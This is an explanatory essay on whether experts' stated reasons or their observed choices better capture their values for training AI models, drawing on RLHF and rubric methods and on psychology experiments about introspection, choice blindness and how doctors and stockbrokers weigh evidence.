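# Whether stated reasons or observed choices better capture expert values for model training

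## What it means for a model to capture an expert's values

Developers who train an AI model for medicine, law or other skilled work want it to share the priorities of people who are good at that work. Experts can convey those priorities through *stated reasons*, which are explanations, rules, scoring guides or statements of principle that say what matters. They can also convey them through *observed choices*, which are decisions the model learns from, such as a diagnosis or a pick of the better of two documents. The two often disagree, so developers have to decide which to trust, and for what purpose.

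Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2012), in *Inferred vs. Stated Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*, gave 571 Norwegian general practitioners and hospital consultants 12 choices, each between two invented medicines for an invented patient. The medicines differed in effectiveness, total cost, cost to the patient, the patient's own preference and the doctor's experience with them. Afterwards the researchers asked which factors, if any, the doctors had chosen to ignore. A quarter named the cost to the patient, but the group's choices implied that only 1% had ignored it according to one statistical model, or 11% according to another that fitted the data better.

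Those two figures are estimates too. Each model estimates a weight for every factor and the probability that a doctor ignores it, using the numbers that make the doctors' actual choices most likely. A doctor who cares only slightly about a factor can look like one who ignores it, which is one reason the models disagree. The figures also describe the group, so they don't show that any individual doctor was inconsistent. Still, the gap is large under either model.

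Doctors have a reason to understate how much cost matters to them. In *GPs' implicit prioritization through clinical choices*, Riise, Hole and colleagues (2016) point to the international medical oath, which puts the patient's health first and, read literally, rules out considering costs to society. Yet the 907 GPs they surveyed in Norway, Scotland and England were less likely to choose a medicine the higher its total cost, other things equal. Most doctors would probably admit that cost affects their choices, since doctors said costs are important in all eight surveys that covered the question in the systematic review *Physician Awareness of Drug Cost*.

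A minority of physicians say that cost never matters, yet their prescriptions vary with cost. If a developer wants a model to stand in for one of these physicians, should the model learn the stated rule or the prescribing pattern?

### Four ways to train on an expert

Developers start with a language model that has already learned to continue text, and they can then involve the expert in several ways. The most direct is imitation, in which the expert writes good answers, called demonstrations, and the developers adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. If the demonstrations are the physician's past prescriptions, the model can learn the cost pattern along with everything else, even if no one has noticed it.

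A second route uses pairwise comparisons. The expert sees two answers and picks the better one. From many such picks the developers fit a *reward model*, a model that gives any answer a score, and then train the main model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

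$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose two medicines differ only in price, and the cheaper one scores 1.4 and the other 0.6. The formula turns this gap of 0.8 into a 69% chance that the physician picks the cheaper one. If price carried no weight, the scores would be equal and the chance would be 50%. In training, the developer works backwards, observing that the physician picked the cheaper medicine 69 times in 100 and inferring a gap of 0.8. The basic choice formula that Hole and colleagues used reduces to this one when there are two options, with each medicine's score being a weighted sum of its features. The developer can't tell from the gap why the physician chose the cheaper medicine, because thrift, habit and a mistaken belief that cheap medicines are gentler would all produce the same number.

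A rubric turns what the expert says into a score directly. It is a list of written criteria with points attached, and in the standard form that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out, the reward for an answer *y* to a question *x* is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and *s* the mark the answer earns on it. Suppose the physician allots 5 points for checking interactions with other drugs, 3 for stating the dose and 2 for explaining side effects. An answer that does everything except state the dose gets 7 out of 10. Often another language model does the marking. Our physician would write no line about cost, and training on the rubric would then give the model no direct instruction about cost at all, leaving it with whatever habit it had before.

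The last route is a constitution, a document of principles, often with reasons, that a model learns to follow. Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. A constitution fixes the criteria in advance, while a rubric can adapt them to each question. The physician's constitution might include "choose what is best for the patient, whatever it costs", and the model would have to work out what that means for each prescription.

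### From human feedback to mixed methods

Comparisons were the first method to become standard. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to a language model, InstructGPT. It trained the model on demonstrations first, then used people's comparisons to train a reward model, which scored the language model's outputs during reinforcement learning (training by trial and score). Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

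Late in 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which Shan and Shao credit with pioneering the use of explicit written principles to guide a model's feedback on answers. The method had two stages. In the first, the model drafted answers to harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote them using the principles, and the developers trained it on the rewrites. In the second, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human judgments of harmlessness in the reward model's training data. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons. The principles therefore entered training largely through a model's choices.

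By 2026 the two approaches overlap. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers no program can check, and it lists methods that convert one into the other. Some generate artificial comparisons from rubrics, while others use comparisons to learn how to write rubrics or to derive new ones during training. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, think developers now rely more on stated criteria than on observed choices, improving modern models mainly through constitutions, rubrics and automatic checks.

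### Prediction, endorsement and transfer

There are at least three standards for "capturing" a value, and whether a model should be trained on the physician's stated rule or pattern of choices depends on which standard is used.

*Prediction*, or how often the model correctly predicts the expert's next decision, is the easiest standard to measure. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses it to compare choices with written instructions. In the study, 267 American adults chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the written instructions, and both predicted the same person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for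 a copy given no information about the person. Two well-chosen past decisions were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions.

The three-point lead is modest, and results varied considerably between people. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. People also couldn't reliably tell which suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, a rate that chance could explain. The participants were members of the public choosing between gambles. An expert with years of practice at explaining decisions might write better instructions, or might have more to explain.

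*Endorsement* means what the expert accepts on reflection. Suppose someone shows the physician the 69 in 100. The physician may defend the choices because money saved on one prescription pays for another patient's care. In that case, the choices expressed the physician's considered value better than the stated rule did. Or the physician may be dismayed and resolve to stop. In that case, the stated rule was the better expression, and a model that copies the prescriptions would predict the physician's choices better but reproduce a fault. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people's reports of what they prefer tend to reflect ideals and intentions but also what is socially desirable to say, so an expert's first statement does not settle what the expert would endorse.

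*Transfer* is whether the trained model acts well in situations unlike those in its training. A model can fail at this whether it learned from the physician's stated rule or from the pattern in the physician's choices. A model that follows the rule "cost never matters" may recommend a ruinously expensive drug for a trivial gain. A model that learned from everyday prescriptions how much weight to give cost may apply the same weight to a rare disease and withhold the only effective treatment.

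Choices also reflect where people made them. Riise and colleagues measured how much extra public spending GPs would accept for each advantage of a medicine. GPs in England and Scotland would accept more spending to give patients the medicine they preferred than to raise effectiveness from 60% to 90%. In Norway there was weak evidence of the opposite order. Response rates were low, between about 17% and 25%, and the researchers do not claim that the health systems caused the difference. But a model trained on Norwegian choices would apply Norwegian trade-offs in Scotland, and testing how well it predicts Norwegian doctors' choices would not reveal the mismatch.

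How a model is trained also affects how well its behaviour transfers to new settings. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) summarises experiments by Kutasov and colleagues in which ordinary RLHF on chat conversations transferred poorly, while training on specially written documents improved behaviour both in chat and when the model acted as an agent.

### Why words and choices come apart

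A gap between what experts say and what they do can have quite different causes, and each points to a different remedy.

Experts sometimes cannot report how they reach a judgment. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of a judgment people cannot put into words. They collected 317 million real-world verdicts on 2.8 million texts, such as accepted papers, merged computer code and upvoted jokes, and predicted them first with programs and written criteria, then with a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. They found that people could articulate at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They do not call the remainder tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot express, and say only that they have ruled out competing explanations. The verdicts also came largely from crowds,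 editors and juries, and the remainder grew as more people took part in the judgment, so it could well be smaller for a single physician.

Someone else may be able to put into words what experts cannot. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared two kinds of guidance for a model that responds to students' mistakes. One came from expert tutors' conversations, the other from interviews in which expert tutors had described a three-step method. The guidance from conversations led to better responses, though part of the difference seems due to the rigid three-step format. Ellis and Huang saw something similar with their lotteries. When Claude read a person's 13 choices and wrote the instructions itself, accuracy rose to 73%, not significantly different from the accuracy with the choices themselves. People had trouble writing down preferences that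 could be expressed well enough in words.

In other cases the expert could report truthfully but doesn't. Hole and colleagues tentatively suggest this explanation for the doctors they studied, who may have wanted to signal that the patient's costs were not their main concern. Even so, doctors who said they had ignored a factor were more likely, judging by their choices, to have ignored it, and statistical models that accounted for the reports fitted substantially better.

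The remaining possibility is that experts mean what they say but their conduct falls short of it. Drug prices are again an example. According to a research summary from New York University's Stern School of Business, physicians choose the cheapest of three drugs for their patient only about 38% of the time, roughly as often as if they picked at random. They do not appear to know what the individual patient will pay. *Physician Awareness of Drug Cost* found that, across decades of surveys, only 31% of doctors' estimates came within 20% or 25% of the true cost. A model trained on these prescriptions would learn to disregard the patient's bill, even though the doctors say they care about it. In the NYU researchers' model, showing primary care physicians the actual prices raises the share of patients on their cheapest drug by 7 to 33 percentage points, which suggests that doctors do care about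 the price but lack the information. Fatigue or temptation could also keep experts from acting on values they sincerely hold.

The physician who denies that cost matters may not notice its influence, may be denying it for show, or may sincerely hold the rule that cost shouldn't matter but keep breaking it. In the first two cases, the prescriptions are the better guide to what drives the decisions. In the third, the rule is the better guide to what the physician values. A developer who has only the statement and the prescriptions cannot tell which case applies and needs further evidence, such as the physician's reaction to the figures.

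### Where the two sources overlap

Stated reasons and observed choices overlap. Writing a rubric involves choices, such as giving drug interactions 5 points and side effects 2. The Norwegian doctors' choices were answers to a questionnaire about an imaginary patient, and Riise and colleagues call this sort of data "stated preference data". Demonstrations can also include reasons. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) describes training a model on experts' creative decisions together with the reasoning behind them. The method deliberately leaves out reactions such as "this sentence doesn't read right", on the ground that nobody can turn them into reusable reasoning, so it loses some of what the expert knows in order to give the model material it can learn from.

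A model given both sources still needs a way to rank them when they conflict. Ellis and Huang found that when a person's past lottery choices and written instructions pointed to different options, a Claude model given both followed the instructions 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. They connect the difference to Anthropic's use of constitutions and OpenAI's use of human feedback. This explanation is plausible, but two models are weak evidence for it.

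## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

A developer who asks experts to write a rubric assumes that they know roughly what drives their judgments. Psychologists have tested that assumption for half a century, mostly on students and passers-by. They usually change something that affects people's choices, ask those people to explain their choices, and see whether they mention what was changed.

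### Explanations an outsider could have given

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments on whether people know why they chose and added several of their own. In one, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

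In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered quick association questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Almost none mentioned the word pairs. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

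People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read an excerpt from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read that description, 86% said it made the excerpt more moving, but students who never saw it found the excerpt just as moving.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they made a choice usually work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than looking inward. A stocking's knit or weave seems a plausible reason for liking it, while its position on the table doesn't. If so, an outsider who knows only the bare facts should explain a choice about as well as the person who made it.

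Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. A second group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the details' real effects, where 1 is a perfect match, and the second group's guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports were very inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the second group's guesses were about as bad.

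The result is striking, but each correlation rests on five details and on group averages, so it can't show whether any individual knew her own reasons. Critics have disputed the statistics, and a reanalysis found signs that participants had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims went too far.

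The claim matters for training even in a weaker form. A physician who says that cost never affects a prescription may be repeating a theory of how good doctors behave, one that any patient could have supplied. From a rubric made of such theories, a developer would learn little beyond what textbooks already cover.

The stockings experiment shows that observed choices can mislead too. A model trained on the shoppers' picks would learn that stockings on the right are better, a rule the shoppers would reject. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose, but the reasons they gave may still have fairly described what they wanted from stockings.

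### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked the wrong questions. They argued that people can report whatever they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. People who think aloud during a task report those contents, which doesn't change their thinking as long as nobody asks for anything extra. People who explain the task later have to retrieve the steps from long-term memory and often fill the gaps by guessing. They are likely to guess even more when asked for a general account of many trials.

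In one study in the 1977 review, participants took electric shocks after swallowing a placebo pill. Those who believed that the pill caused palpitations tolerated four times as much current as the others. The researchers inferred that these participants had blamed the pill for their symptoms. The experimenter then told them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical answer was that the participant used to build radios and had perhaps got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon point out that a question like this doesn't clearly ask for a memory. Participants had never compared themselves with people in another group, so they could only theorise about why they differed.

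The two sides read the same experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and most of them found the solution within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson stress that people who had also seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon stress that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in several steps did mention Maier's hint, and that those who didn't mention it had reached the solution all at once, so they had no intermediate step to remember.

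When people report as they go, their words and actions can match very closely. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated a rule on every trial. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. Sorting cards by an explicit rule is much simpler than diagnosing a patient, so this shows only what is possible under good conditions.

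Their account favours collecting an expert's reasons case by case, during the work, whereas a rubric is usually a general summary written away from any case. But a rubric can set out how cases *should* be decided rather than describe how the expert decides them, and an expert may be right about how they should be decided while knowing little about what caused past decisions.

### Choice blindness

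Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's explanation was false. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained that nobody was continuing the work and offered their own method, *choice blindness*.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the first experiment. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. On a swap trial, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the copy of the rejected one to the participant, covering the chosen photograph with a sleeve. The participant picked up the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

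Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% counting people who reported a suspicion afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones.

Some of those explanations cited features that only the swapped face had, so those features can't have been the reasons for the original choice. Others fitted only the original face. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her for her smile. The experiment shows that people can sincerely and fluently give an explanation that has nothing to do with their choice. Explanations of real choices may still usually be true, but their fluency and confidence aren't evidence of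 it.

Choice blindness occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. In Hall (2010), people tasting jam and smelling tea noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they missed at least half.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) applies the same trick to moral opinions. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general principles and the rest rated current controversies. The researchers then used a removable slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. When asked to explain their answers, people corrected or later reported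 44% of the reversals on principles and 50% of those on controversies. Overall, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected.

People caught more reversals when they held firmer opinions on a statement, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. People who considered their moral convictions stronger in general were no better at catching them. The statements were principles of the kind found in constitutions, and switches went unnoticed about as often as in some choices between jams. An expert's one-time written endorsement of a list of principles may therefore tell a developer less about the expert's values than it appears to.

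### A guided interview as a reply

People may notice more swaps when someone helps them remember making the choice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with one change. After one of the three swaps, the experimenter handed over the card face down and interviewed the participant about the moment of choosing. The experimenter asked what the participant had been seeing, hearing and feeling, and steered them back whenever they started justifying the choice. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps with this help, but did about as badly as in the original experiment without it.

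Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware with expert guidance. The large effect shows that poor performance in the original experiment wasn't a fixed limit. But participants only need to remember which face they chose to notice a swap. An interview that brings that face vividly to mind would help them notice even if their account of why they chose it remained wrong. The result supports careful interviewing as a way to recover what happened in a decision, but is weaker evidence that the interview recovers its causes.

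### Choice blindness in people who label AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the experiment on the kind of comparisons used to train reward models. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public training dataset. For four of the comparisons, Wu then showed workers the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

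The workers' justifications look less alarming. Only 21% clearly described the swapped answer, while 34.5% described the answer the worker had chosen, and about as many were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). Language models did most of this sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, more workers seem to have kept their original reasons than invented new ones. Nine workers who had raised no objections described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Some people evidently notice the swap but don't mention it, perhaps because they assume the website made a mistake.

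Wu argues that it makes no difference to a developer whether a worker misses a swap or notices it and says nothing, because both leave the same bad label in the data. But in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers. The website records the worker's pick before asking for any justification, so later defending the wrong answer does not change the original label. A better test of the labels would be whether the same worker makes the same pick a week later, which Wu leaves to future research. Wu's workers agreed with the labels already in the data only 56% of the time, little better than chance. This is indirect evidence that picks are unstable, but it could equally reflect disagreement between people.

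Developers might not notice if many labels were arbitrary. Wu flipped a share of the labels at random and trained reward models on the result. With 10% flipped, one model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by less than a percentage point. Flipping about 16% halved the average gap between that model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while halving the gap in a larger model took about 33%. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly eliminated the gap in both models. People's choices are also likely to be least stable on such pairs.

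### When explaining changes the choice

Wu suggests, among other remedies, making labellers state their criteria before they commit to an answer. Two experiments in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) give some reason for caution. In the first, 49 students rated strawberry jams, some after analysing why they felt as they did about each one. The students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts' ratings than those who simply tasted and rated. In the second, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups moved away from expert opinion.

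A likely explanation is that people asked for reasons give the ones that come easily to mind, then adjust their preference to fit. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a changed preference isn't necessarily worse and might be better informed. They still expect harm in many cases, because people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons.

Writing a justification for a pairwise comparison may change a labeller's choice if it comes first, and the justification may be a guess about the choice if it comes afterwards. A developer could find out which matters more by asking only some labellers to explain themselves and comparing the two groups' choices. The effect could well be different for experts. Wilson and Schooler judged students' ratings against experts' ratings, so their experiments don't show whether experts rate worse when they explain themselves.

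### Moral principles that people apply but can't state

Some principles show up in people's judgments but not in their explanations. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, asked people to judge pairs of moral dilemmas that differed in one respect, and then to justify judging them differently. People's judgments followed three principles: it is worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, as a means to an end than as a foreseen side effect, and through physical contact than without it.

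Most people could state the principle about acting, but far fewer could state the one about means and side effects, even though they had just applied it. Many could identify physical contact as the difference between two cases, but some of them then denied that contact should matter morally.

If these people wrote a constitution, they would probably leave out the distinction between means and side effects, though many philosophers defend it and they might well endorse it themselves once someone pointed it out. A model trained on their judgments would learn that distinction, but also an aversion to physical contact that some of them reject. As with the physician's prescriptions, showing people the pattern in their judgments would let them say which parts they endorse.

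### From lay people to experts

Most of these experiments involved people with little practice at the task and little at stake. Wu acknowledges that professional labellers may behave differently from online workers. The moral survey gives a small hint of this. Politically active people immediately caught more reversals in statements about current controversies than in statements about abstract principles. Knowing a subject well may therefore protect specific opinions about it more than general ones. If that holds for experts, their rulings on particular cases would be steadier than their principles, but the comparison was secondary and the sample was modest.

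Practice could also make experts' explanations worse. Ericsson and Simon argue that as people repeat a task, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so people can't report them. They compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it faster but hides its workings. Chess grandmasters who think aloud often leave out the information that led them straight to a move. Experts may therefore say least about the parts of their work they do best, a problem that researchers try to solve when they interview surgeons. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice that a record of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", so an expert's failure to mention a cue is poor evidence that the cue doesn't matter.

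Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers report the weights they give to evidence with at least some accuracy, which was rare in the research they reviewed. They attributed this to professional schooling, which teaches explicit rules about what evidence should count. Practitioners who get regular feedback on whether they follow these rules can describe their decisions by reciting them.

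To test whether experts have private knowledge of how they decide, Nisbett and Wilson proposed asking stockbrokers how much weight they give each piece of evidence and how much weight the broker at the next desk gives it. If the second answer predicts a broker's decisions as well as the first, the broker is reporting the rules of the trade, not private knowledge. Those rules might still be worth training on, but a developer could get them from a textbook instead of interviews.

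## How stockbrokers and doctors say they weigh evidence, and how they do

Researchers can use *judgment analysis* to check whether stockbrokers or doctors describe their own judgment correctly. This statistical method infers how much each cue, or piece of information about a case, influences a person's judgments, without relying on what the person says. Researchers then compare the inferred weights with the weights the person reports. The closer the match, the better the person's *self-insight*.

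### Inferring weights from judgments

The researcher first invents cases that combine the cues in different ways. For example, the cases could be patients who may need a cholesterol-lowering drug and who differ only in whether they have very high cholesterol, diabetes or a family history of heart disease. Those three cues make eight possible patients. A physician rates how likely they would be to prescribe the drug to each patient, from 0 to 100.

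| Very high cholesterol | Diabetes | Family history | Physician's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 |
| no | no | yes | 25 |
| no | yes | no | 35 |
| no | yes | yes | 40 |
| yes | no | no | 50 |
| yes | no | yes | 55 |
| yes | yes | no | 65 |
| yes | yes | yes | 70 |

The next step is to fit a regression, which is the equation that predicts the ratings from the cues with the least error. If C, D and F stand for cholesterol, diabetes and family history, and each is 1 when the patient has the feature and 0 otherwise, the equation is

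$$\text{rating} = 20 + 30C + 15D + 5F$$

Because every combination appears once, each weight is the difference between two averages. Patients with very high cholesterol average 60 and the others average 30, so cholesterol gets a weight of 30. Real ratings never fit this neatly, partly because experts are inconsistent and partly because they use rules that a weighted sum can't express.

Finally, the researcher asks the physician to divide 100 points among the cues according to their influence. Suppose the physician gives cholesterol 40 points, diabetes 30 and family history 30, but the inferred weights on the same scale are 60, 30 and 10. The physician has then underrated cholesterol and credited family history with three times its real influence.

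The size of the mismatch depends on how the researcher defines importance. Some researchers use the share of the variation in ratings that each cue explains, which depends on the square of its weight. Squaring the weights of 30, 15 and 5 gives 900, 225 and 25, or shares of 78%, 20% and 2%. The physician's self-insight looks much worse by this measure, even though the judgments are the same.

Correlated cues cause a deeper problem. Suppose the researcher uses real patients instead of invented ones, and every patient in the sample has either both very high cholesterol and diabetes or neither. The physician rates the patients with both conditions 45 points higher, but the ratings don't show how to divide those points between the two. Weights of 30 for cholesterol and 15 for diabetes fit perfectly, and so do 45 and 0, or 0 and 45. All three equations would predict the physician's ratings equally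 well for other patients with both conditions or neither. But for a new patient with diabetes, normal cholesterol and no family history, they predict ratings of 35, 20 and 65, respectively.

When two cues are imperfectly correlated, a researcher can still estimate their weights, but less precisely. At a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on each weight is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if the cues were uncorrelated, and the researcher needs roughly five times as many cases to get the same precision. Developers who train on experts' everyday decisions face the same difficulty, because features of real cases tend to occur together. A model can predict those decisions well and still have the wrong weights for a case where features that usually occur together do not.

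### Two stockbrokers and 128 invented companies

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, applied the method to two stockbrokers, each with about three years' experience. He asked one of them, Broker A, for the fewest factors he could comfortably base a recommendation on. Broker A picked 11 from Standard & Poor's reference reports, including dividend yield, price-to-earnings ratio and share price trends, and gave an elaborate rationale for each.

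If every factor is set to one of two levels, such as high or low, there are 2,048 possible companies. Slovic chose a balanced set of 128, which meant assuming that complicated interactions among many factors were negligible. The brokers took the cases home in a notebook and rated each company from 1 (a strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (a strong recommendation to buy). Rating the full set took nine to ten and a half hours.

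Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone who chose stocks in a similar way, yet their ratings correlated only 0.32. Near-term prospects influenced Broker A most, while Broker B relied most on the yearly trend in earnings. Both still described their general styles correctly. Broker A called himself a technical analyst, someone who gives particular weight to price and volume charts, and he used the charts more than Broker B did. Broker B considered himself more of a "fundamentalist" and relied more on company accounts.

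Only six of Broker A's 11 essential factors had a statistically significant effect of their own on his ratings, meaning one too large to easily attribute to chance. Four of the other five mattered in combination with other factors. A high dividend yield, for example, made him more favourable to a company whose profit margins were falling and less favourable to one whose margins were rising. These effects nearly cancelled out, so yield seemed irrelevant on average. The number of shares outstanding was the only factor with no detectable influence, alone or in combination.

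Some of the combinations may be flukes. Eleven factors make 55 pairs, of which two or three would look significant by chance, and five did for Broker A. Two of those five are less likely to be flukes because they also appeared in Broker B's ratings in almost the same form. The combination of yield and margins wasn't one of those two. When Slovic showed Broker A graphs of three combinations, the broker readily explained each one. He said, for example, that falling earnings and a rising share price might mean that "smart money" expected earnings to recover. That may be how he reasoned, but people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they had never made.

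After the brokers had rated all the companies, Slovic asked them to divide 100 points among the factors. He compared these points with weights inferred from their ratings. When he based the weights on how far each factor moved the ratings, Broker A's points were extremely close and Broker B's were less accurate. When he based them on each factor's share of the variation in the ratings, both brokers' points were far off. In Broker A's ratings, near-term prospects had about five times the weight of the past year's performance by the first measure and about 26 times by the second.

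Slovic preferred the measure that made the brokers look better, partly because he thought experts ought to have some insight into their own weighting. That argument is circular if the aim is to find out whether they do. A better reason, at least for training, is that a developer who asks an expert for rubric points wants the size of each effect, not its share of the variation, and Broker A could report effect sizes well.

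### Doctors who name more cues than they use

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, studied 35 general practitioners in south-west England. In one task, 33 of them said how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 invented patients, each described by 13 almost uncorrelated cues. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much each cue had influenced their decisions.

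On average, only four cues had a significant effect on a GP's decisions. The GPs named many more.

| Cue | GPs who said it had a bearing (of 33) | GPs whose decisions showed a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 33 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 31 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 30 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 30 | 7 |
| Smoking | 29 | 14 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 27 | 6 |

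The GPs erred mostly by overrating cues. Cues they rated as important did not always affect their decisions, but those they rated as unimportant seldom did. A rubric based on these ratings would therefore include most of the cues that mattered, along with several that hardly did. But Harries gave the GPs the list of cues to rate, so they might have missed more if they had needed to think of the cues themselves.

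Doctors can use the same cue, such as smoking, in opposite ways. Eleven GPs were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, and three were more likely. In a further study, Harries found that GPs prescribed only to patients they considered at high risk, but some withheld the drug from high-risk patients who smoked. If a developer trained one model on all these decisions, the opposing views would partly cancel out, and the model would learn a weak tendency against prescribing to smokers that few of the GPs had.

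The GPs' stated weights were more alike than their decisions. Harries predicted each GP's decisions from the stated weights and, separately, from the inferred weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between GPs was 0.62 for predictions from the stated weights and 0.46 for predictions from the inferred weights. We would expect this if doctors partly describe what their profession teaches, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed. But in a similar task about preventing migraines, the two figures were almost equal.

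Stated weights were also worse at reproducing decisions. They accounted for 21% of the variation in a typical GP's decisions about the cholesterol drug, compared with 42% for the inferred weights. That comparison is biased towards the inferred weights, because Harries calculated them from the same decisions she tested them on. Weights fitted to 130 random ratings using thirteen cues would still account for about 10% of the variation. But inferred weights also predicted better in studies Harries cites that used new cases.

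Neither set of weights could have predicted these decisions very well, because many GPs were inconsistent. About ten months later they judged 30 of the same patients again, and on average their new answers correlated only 0.35 with the old ones. For migraine drugs the correlation was 0.71. Regression also reveals almost nothing about which cues matter to a doctor whose ratings barely change. One GP, for example, never put the chance of prescribing the cholesterol drug above 35 out of 100. A doctor whose policy is not to prescribe these drugs can easily say so.

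*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) suggests that doctors know which information they paid attention to, which may explain why they say a cue influenced them when it didn't. In one of the paper's studies, 30 GPs chose which information to see before deciding. The cues they chose resembled those they had said were influential, but not those that affected their decisions. For example, a doctor may always check the family history, remember checking it, and seldom change a prescription because of it. If that is right, experts' reports are more useful for listing what a model should check than for deciding how much weight to give each item.

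### Recognising one's own weights

Perhaps people know their weights but can't express them as numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this by showing students the weights inferred from several people's judgments, including their own, and asking which were theirs. In 1989, 7 of 11 students picked out their own weights, which Reilly and Doherty called "an astonishing degree of insight". 35 of 77 did so in 1992.

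Beckstead (2007) points out in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* that the students had help. Reilly and Doherty had replaced every weight that wasn't statistically significant with a zero, and most students said they had looked for the pattern of zeros. If the researchers had used a more lenient threshold for significance, the students would have had fewer zeros to go by.

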